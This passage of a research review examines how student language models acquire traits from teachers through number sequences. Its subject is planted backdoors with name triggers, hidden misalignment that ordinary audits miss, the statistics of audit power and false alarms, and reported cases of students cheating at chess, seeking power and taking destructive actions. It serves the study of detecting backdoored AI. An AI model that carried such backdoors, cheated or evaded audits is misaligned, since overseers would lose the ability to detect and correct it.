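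This is also a problem for the proof, which assumes plain gradient descent and so does not cover Adam, the optimiser with which language models most reliably pick up the trait. In the example with two weights, the student's step was proportional to (4, 2). Adam's first step changes every weight by about the same amount, so it would be proportional to (1, 1). The overlap with the teacher's change is then 3 − 4 = −1, and the student moves away from the teacher.

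Direct evidence from language models shows that LoRA is not essential, since full fine-tuning can also pass on preferences if students have enough sequences. None of the explanations yet accounts for why low-rank LoRA needs so much less data. The steering-vector account suggests a possible reason, since a low-rank change is well suited to adding a single vector. Consistent with this, Nief and colleagues found that at ranks below 64, the largest single component of the LoRA change was enough to restore most of the effect.

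## Backdoors and traits that do not show in tests

In most experiments so far, a student model that has picked up a preference for owls shows it when asked to name its favourite animal. A backdoor is harder to find because the behaviour appears only when the input contains its trigger, such as a name or phrase.

*Beyond Owls* tested whether number sequences can pass on a backdoor. The researchers trained three teachers to answer in French when a prompt included a woman's name and in English otherwise. Each teacher wrote number sequences, which contained no names and no French, for its own student. The students answered in French 23.5% of the time on average when a prompt included a woman's name, and never when it included a man's name or no name. Women's names that the teachers had not seen in training triggered French in 20.2% of answers.

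Each student had its own teacher and its own data, so these are three independent runs, and few experiments on animal preferences have as many. They leave little doubt that the backdoor passed on, because even the weakest student answered in French 15.0% of the time. The size of the effect is far less certain, because the strongest student reached 38.8% and the usual 95% interval for the average of three such different results runs from below zero to more than 55%.

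These students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token, which carry more information than the numbers it wrote. A student trained only on the written numbers needed 50 times as many sequences. It answered 17.0% of prompts with women's names in French at one point in training, but only 8.5% at the end.

Another attempt to pass a backdoor from teacher to student failed. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained teacher agents (models that act by calling software tools) to choose destructive actions only after a trigger phrase. The teachers did so on 18 to 64% of tasks with the trigger and 6 to 12% without it. Their students did not inherit the backdoor. The researchers suspect that the teachers had learned the behaviour too weakly, so this is poor evidence that such backdoors cannot be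 passed on.

### Hidden in the data, hidden in the model, or absent

People who call a trait hidden may mean that nobody can find it in the training data, or that the model does not show it in ordinary tests. Neither means that the model lacks the trait.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The data hide the trait | Good detection tests on the data find nothing | Whether a student trained on the data acquires it |
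| The model hides the trait in ordinary tests | The trait appears under some special condition but not in those tests | Which other conditions bring it out |
| The model does not have the trait | Tests that would probably have found it find nothing | Triggers that nobody tried |

The French backdoor shows why finding no trait in the training data is no evidence that the model has none. Finding a trait in the data doesn't prove that the model picked it up either, since Hu and colleagues recovered animal preferences from datasets that had not passed them on. Passing ordinary tests doesn't distinguish a model with a backdoor from one without, because both would be expected to pass.

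A model can also stop showing harmful behaviour in ordinary tests but still show it in other situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined common treatments for misaligned models. According to a summary in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the treatments suppressed misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it returned when a prompt contained cues from the model's training.

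Clarke and colleagues found that training a student on a suspicious dataset and then testing the student can miss a backdoor. They told a teacher to speak German and had it write number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included harmless number lists, the student answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. A company that buys a file of training data therefore has to test the model it trains on all its data together, not just a model trained on that file.

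### What a clean audit is worth

An auditor who tests a finished model usually has a list of candidate triggers to try. The audit's power to find a backdoor is then

power = P(the list includes a working trigger) × P(the test detects the behaviour once triggered)

Suppose the test detects a triggered backdoor 95% of the time, but only one backdoor in ten has a trigger on the auditor's list. The test's power is then 9.5%, so a clean result is very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. The auditor can measure the 95% rate in the laboratory, but nobody can work out the one-in-ten figure from the audit, because it depends on triggers the auditor did not think of.

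An input that resembles the trigger can sometimes activate a backdoor. In another of Clarke's experiments, the trigger was a particular system prompt, and 15.7% of the student's answers were misaligned when it was present. With a similar prompt, 9.5% were misaligned, compared with 4.5% under an ordinary prompt. Unfamiliar women's names also triggered the French backdoor. But of the names the researchers tried, only "Michael" triggered Clarke's German backdoor, so an auditor would have had to try that name to find it.

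Even without a backdoor, how often a hidden trait appears can depend on the kind of request. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a student with a teacher that had learned to give harmful summaries of sports texts. The student gave harmful answers to 22.2% of requests for medical advice but only 8.5% of requests for medical tutoring. An auditor who tested only tutoring would have badly underestimated how often the student gave harmful medical advice.

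Researchers can measure how often an audit detects backdoors by planting them in some models, mixing those with clean models, and giving them all to auditors who do not know which are which. A useful estimate requires many planted backdoors. If the auditors find 8 out of 10, the 95% interval for their detection rate is 44% to 97%, but if they find 80 out of 100, it is 71% to 87%. As with signals planted in training data, the estimate applies only to backdoors like the planted ones. In *Beyond Owls* and in Clarke's experiments, the researchers chose the triggers themselves and knew what to test, so their results do not show how often an outside auditor would succeed.

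Dang and colleagues tested the judge model they used to screen training data. They gave it five destructive plans that their keyword filter would have missed and three harmless plans. It flagged all five destructive plans and none of the harmless ones, but with so few cases, this result is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 48%. The judge then flagged one of 1,200 training examples, and students trained on the rest still acquired the destructive habit. The test showed that the judge could recognise destructive plans, but not whether it would recognise whatever passed the habit on, because nobody knew what that was.

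Detectors that select data for removal also need to be compared with random removal. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict from training data which kinds of misalignment a model will develop, so that developers can remove the examples responsible. On a mostly harmless set of conversations, this filtering slightly reduced misalignment in all four models tested. But on GPT-4.1, removing the same number of examples at random reduced it more, and a second run of the selection gave the same ordering. There was little misalignment to remove, so the result does not show that the method fails on worse data. Without the random comparison, though, the researchers could have credited the detector with a benefit that came from having less data.

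### False alarms

Suppose a company audits 1,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor. The audit finds 80% of the backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of the other models.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a backdoor | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Has no backdoor | About 50 | About 940 | 990 |

Although the audit is quite good, only about 14% of the models it flags have a backdoor. Passing the audit reduces the probability that a model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.2%.

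If the audit found only 20% of the backdoors, it would flag about 52 models instead of 58. The number of false alarms varies by chance by about 7 from one batch of 1,000 to the next, so the company could not tell from the number of flags whether its audit was good or nearly useless. To find out, it would need to test the audit on models with deliberately planted backdoors.

False alarms also build up within a single model when an auditor tries many triggers. Suppose the auditor tries 1,000 phrases and collects 50 answers with each. An odd behaviour appears in 2% of answers by chance. With the real trigger, it appears in 25% of answers if the backdoor is strong and 10% if it is weak.

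| Flag a phrase if the behaviour appears in | Expected false alarms | Chance of finding a strong backdoor | Chance of finding a weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 50 answers | 18 | Over 99% | 75% |
| At least 8 of 50 answers | Under 0.01 | 95% | 12% |

The stricter rule almost eliminates false alarms and detects strong backdoors almost as well as the lenient rule, but it misses most weak ones. A better procedure is to start with the lenient rule, collect 50 new answers for each flagged phrase, and apply the same rule again. That leaves about 0.3 false alarms on average and finds the weak backdoor 56% of the time.

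Retesting rules out only results that arose by chance in sampling. For example, a French phrase will make almost any model more likely to answer in French, and this effect will appear however often the auditor repeats the test. Trying the same phrases on the original model would show which ones have ordinary effects like this.

### Owls after ten generations

If a trait does not show in a model's answers, researchers can look for it in the model's internal activity. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, a September 2026 study of ten generations of models, examined both the models' answers and their internal activity. The first teacher in each of its three chains was a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on 90 examples of enthusiasm for owls. Each model in a chain wrote 30,000 number sequences, and the next model trained on those that passed a numbers-only filter.

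The researchers asked every model 20 questions that invited it to choose an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. They also built a probe, which measures how far a model's activity has moved in the direction of an owl-loving teacher's:

probe score = v · (student's activity − original model's activity)

The vector v is the average direction, scaled to length 1, in which fine-tuning on owls moved the teachers. To score each chain, the researchers calculated v from the teachers of the other two, so that a student could not score well just by sharing its own teacher's quirks.

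All three teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Their first students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers. The probe scores fell more slowly. At one of the later layers, the tenth generation's score was still 57.5% of the teachers' score.

The two measures gave different results when the researchers removed the default system prompt, under which the students had been trained. Without it, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but the probe score stayed above zero on every question, at about 30% of its value with the prompt. The teachers still mentioned owls in at least 75% of their answers without the prompt, so the questions could still elicit mentions of owls.

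The owl preference did not pass down every chain. Eight teachers all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, because some teachers kept adding words. The researchers chose two of their three successful chains partly because a high share of the teachers' sequences passed, so the rates of decay may not be typical. A fourth chain began with the teacher whose share was 1.5%, which left only 444 sequences for training, and its students showed no detectable preference. Lack of data probably explains much of that failure. When the researchers trained students on only 444 sequences from a successful teacher, owl mentions fell from 36.7% to 3.9%. Two more teachers, trained with different LoRA settings, also lost most of their sequences to the filter, and their first students mentioned owls in 1.7% and 0% of answers.

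### Does the probe measure a love of owls?

The failed chain helps test the probe. With the usual prompt, its students scored about 25 to 31 on the probe. The tenth-generation students of the successful chains scored 26 to 31 without the prompt. Neither group talked about owls in these conditions. It would be inconsistent to treat such similar scores as a hidden preference in the successful chains but as a failure to transmit in the failed one.

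Another test also distinguished the successful chains from the failed one. The researchers took the average difference between a tenth-generation student's activity and the original model's, and added it to the original model while it was answering. With the differences from successful chains, the original model mentioned owls in up to 21.1% of answers with the prompt and 18.9% without it. With the difference from the failed chain, it never mentioned owls in 180 answers under either condition. The difference from a control chain that had started without any preference also produced no mentions of owls.

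So the students in the successful chains carried something that can produce talk of owls. But the researchers had measured the difference with the usual prompt present, and the largest amount they added was 93% as large as the model's typical activity at that layer. The experiment does not show that the smaller difference remaining without the prompt could produce any talk of owls. Adding that smaller difference at its natural size would be a closer test.

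This resembles the standard reasoning about unconscious priming, although asking for a favourite animal is an indirect measure here, and the probe is more like a brain recording than like either priming measure. The inference still has the same weakness, because the two measures may differ in sensitivity. Counting owls gives a yes or no for each answer, while the probe can register a tiny shift on every question.

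Suppose that without the prompt, a student has a 0.5% chance of mentioning owls in each answer, compared with 0.01% for the original model. The student would mention owls 50 times as often, but 180 independent answers would still contain no owls about 41% of the time. The researchers could have compared the probability that each model gave to the word "owl", as Zhao and Zhong did for their traits. If that probability was higher in the students, the preference was weaker without the prompt but still affected behaviour.

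Several other results would make the probe more convincing. Students that learned to prefer eagles should score low on it; otherwise, it may be measuring a general preference for animals. Removing the owl direction from a student should stop it from talking about owls, but the study did not test this. Among models that show no preference for owls, those with higher probe scores should be more likely to reveal one under another prompt or pass it on to their own students.

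Even a good probe of this kind would not solve the auditor's problem because, unlike the method of Egan and colleagues, it works only if the auditor already knows the trait and has teachers that show it. The researchers also tried directions calculated from the original model alone. A direction meant to contrast owls with dolphins gave positive scores, but so did a decoy built only from questions about dolphins.

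### Misalignment passed from teacher to student

A preference for owls is harmless, so the safety case depends on whether misalignment passes on too. Several groups have now tested that directly.

| Study | Students learned from | Behaviour counted | Students | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askin and colleagues | Filtered everyday answers | Harmful answers | 57.6% | 6.7% (untrained model) |
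| Askin and colleagues | Answers to maths problems | Harmful answers | 25.6% | 6.7% (untrained model) |
| Dang and colleagues | Plans for safe tasks | Episodes ending in destruction | 33.9% | 6.4% (untrained), 11.2% (control student) |
| *Beyond Owls* | Number sequences | Attempts to cheat at chess | 58.3% | 10.9% (untrained), at most 7.3% (control students) |

The chess experiment has the best controls. The teacher was a copy of Qwen3.6-27B with a steering vector that made it cheat, for example by changing the state of the game. Some control students learned from numbers generated by an ordinary teacher, and others from numbers generated by teachers with random steering vectors of the same strength. No control student cheated more than the untrained model. The three students of the cheating teacher cheated in 50.0%, 62.5% and 62.5% of games. They also won 43.2% of games against an engine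 that they could beat only by cheating, so the finding does not depend on a judge model. As in the backdoor experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities.

Askin and colleagues found high rates with ordinary text, where leakage is also most plausible. They used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to filter the training answers and to score the students. If it missed some subtly harmful advice, that advice could have stayed in the data. Such leakage was less likely with the maths problems, where the rate was much lower. The paper also reports the best result from several learning rates, which makes the figures somewhat too high.

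The table's comparison with an untrained model does not control for the effect of fine-tuning on any teacher's answers. Other results in the paper suggest that this effect is small. When aligned teachers trained students that were already misaligned, the students' rates fell close to those of the original model. In another experiment, students trained on the same text but had to match the probabilities of different misaligned teachers. Their average rate of harmful answers was 52.8% with one teacher and 12.8% with another. Keeping the first teacher and changing the text made almost no difference (51.7%).

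Dang's experiments show why a good control student is needed. In a test where agents had to commit to one action immediately, students of the destructive teacher chose a destructive action on 35.5% of tasks, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. But control students, whose teacher was trained on random harmless tasks, did so on 16.4%, so much of the apparent effect came from learning to act immediately. When agents could investigate before acting, only the destructive teacher's students differed much from the untrained model in their first choice of action.

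The size of this effect is also uncertain. In the first test, the three students scored 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%, so the 1,500 trials make the result look more precise than it is. "Misalignment" may be too strong a word for what the students picked up. The teacher had learned to delete things in tasks where deletion was the right answer, such as removing spam accounts, and its students nearly always obeyed when told not to destroy something.

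Clarke's group tested misalignment and a backdoor together. Their teacher sought power when the user was called Michael and otherwise behaved normally. Students trained on a mixture of its number lists gave misaligned answers to Michael up to 74.6% of the time, and almost never to anyone else. That figure is exaggerated because it comes from the best point in each training run. Even if ten points were equally good, choosing the one with the highest score on 120 answers would add about 6 percentage points. In a smaller test without this selection, two students gave misaligned answers to Michael 14.9% and 17.9% of the time, compared with at most 4.8% for other users.

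These experiments support the claim that harmful behaviour can pass through data with no obvious sign of it. Gisler and colleagues describe animal preferences as a convenient test case for this danger. Such preferences are useful for developing methods, since a filter that misses a preference for dolphins may miss something worse, but they are a poor guide to how readily harmful traits pass on. Preferences for different animals pass on at very different rates even in the same model, and misalignment has to overcome safety training, which does not target animal preferences. In Askin's experiments, student models never became as misaligned as their teachers, whereas aligned teachers restored good behaviour almost completely.

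If a preference did not pass from a teacher model to its student, a company still cannot assume that harmful behaviour did not pass. It needs to test the student for the harmful behaviour itself and for related behaviours. Zhao and Zhong found that a student's largest change was often in a trait similar to the teacher's, so a test that checks only whether the model deletes files could miss that it has started closing accounts.
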